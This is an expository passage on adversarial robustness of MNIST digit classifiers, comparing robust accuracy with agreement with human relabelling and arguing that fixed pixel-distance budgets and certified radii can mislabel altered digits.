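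They then tested several networks on the digits whose labels people had changed. The table compares this with the networks' robust accuracy against an ordinary L0 attack:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 25 pixels | Agreement with people's new labels |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 80% |
| Trained against L-infinity | 0% | 56% |
| Trained against L2 | 40% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% |
| Defence designed for L0 | 45% | 38% |
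| Binary version of ABS | 63% | 47% |

On the new labels, the undefended network agreed with people more often than any defended network did, although the ordinary attack succeeded against it on every image. Greater robustness did not always come with less agreement, since ABS was slightly more robust than the L2-trained network and agreed with people twice as often. The sample is small, and the robust accuracies are only upper bounds.

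Tramèr and colleagues give clearer evidence by comparing networks with the same design, trained against L1 changes of increasing size as a substitute for L0. Training radii of 5, 10 and 15 gave robust accuracies of 41%, 59% and 65% at 25 pixels. The networks agreed with people less often on the altered digits as the training radius grew.

A network can be proven robust and still disagree with people about altered images. One MNIST network was proven to be at least 87% accurate under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on about 60% of 100 digits altered by a program within that limit, and on 12% of 50 digits altered by hand. The proof was correct, but it assumed that every image within the limit kept its original label.

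Ordinary test accuracy can miss this kind of error because MNIST contains few, if any, digits like the altered ones. Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels as an example. It should have little to do with whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, and small changes don't easily alter it. Training on shifted and rotated digits made their L-infinity networks agree with people more often, though those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network.

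Replacing L0 with another simple distance wouldn't solve the problem. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if, for any image, every other image of the same class is closer than every image of a different class. With such a distance, a perfect classifier would need only one example of each digit, because it could give each new image the label of the nearest example. Finding an aligned distance is therefore as hard as solving the classification problem.

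A pixel budget is especially hard to choose for stickers. A 5 by 5 sticker on an MNIST digit covers 25 pixels, and a classifier that kept its label under every 25-pixel change would be wrong about at least half of the 55 relabelled digits. Allowing only square patches would exclude changes that don't fit inside the square, but a well-placed patch might still close the gap in a 3 and make it look like an 8. In a 224 by 224 photograph, a patch covering 2% of the image is about 32 by 32 pixels, large enough to hide or replace a small object.

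The median certified radii on MNIST are 8 to 13 pixels, still below 25. But the program's search gives only an upper bound on h, so some digits may change class with far fewer pixels.
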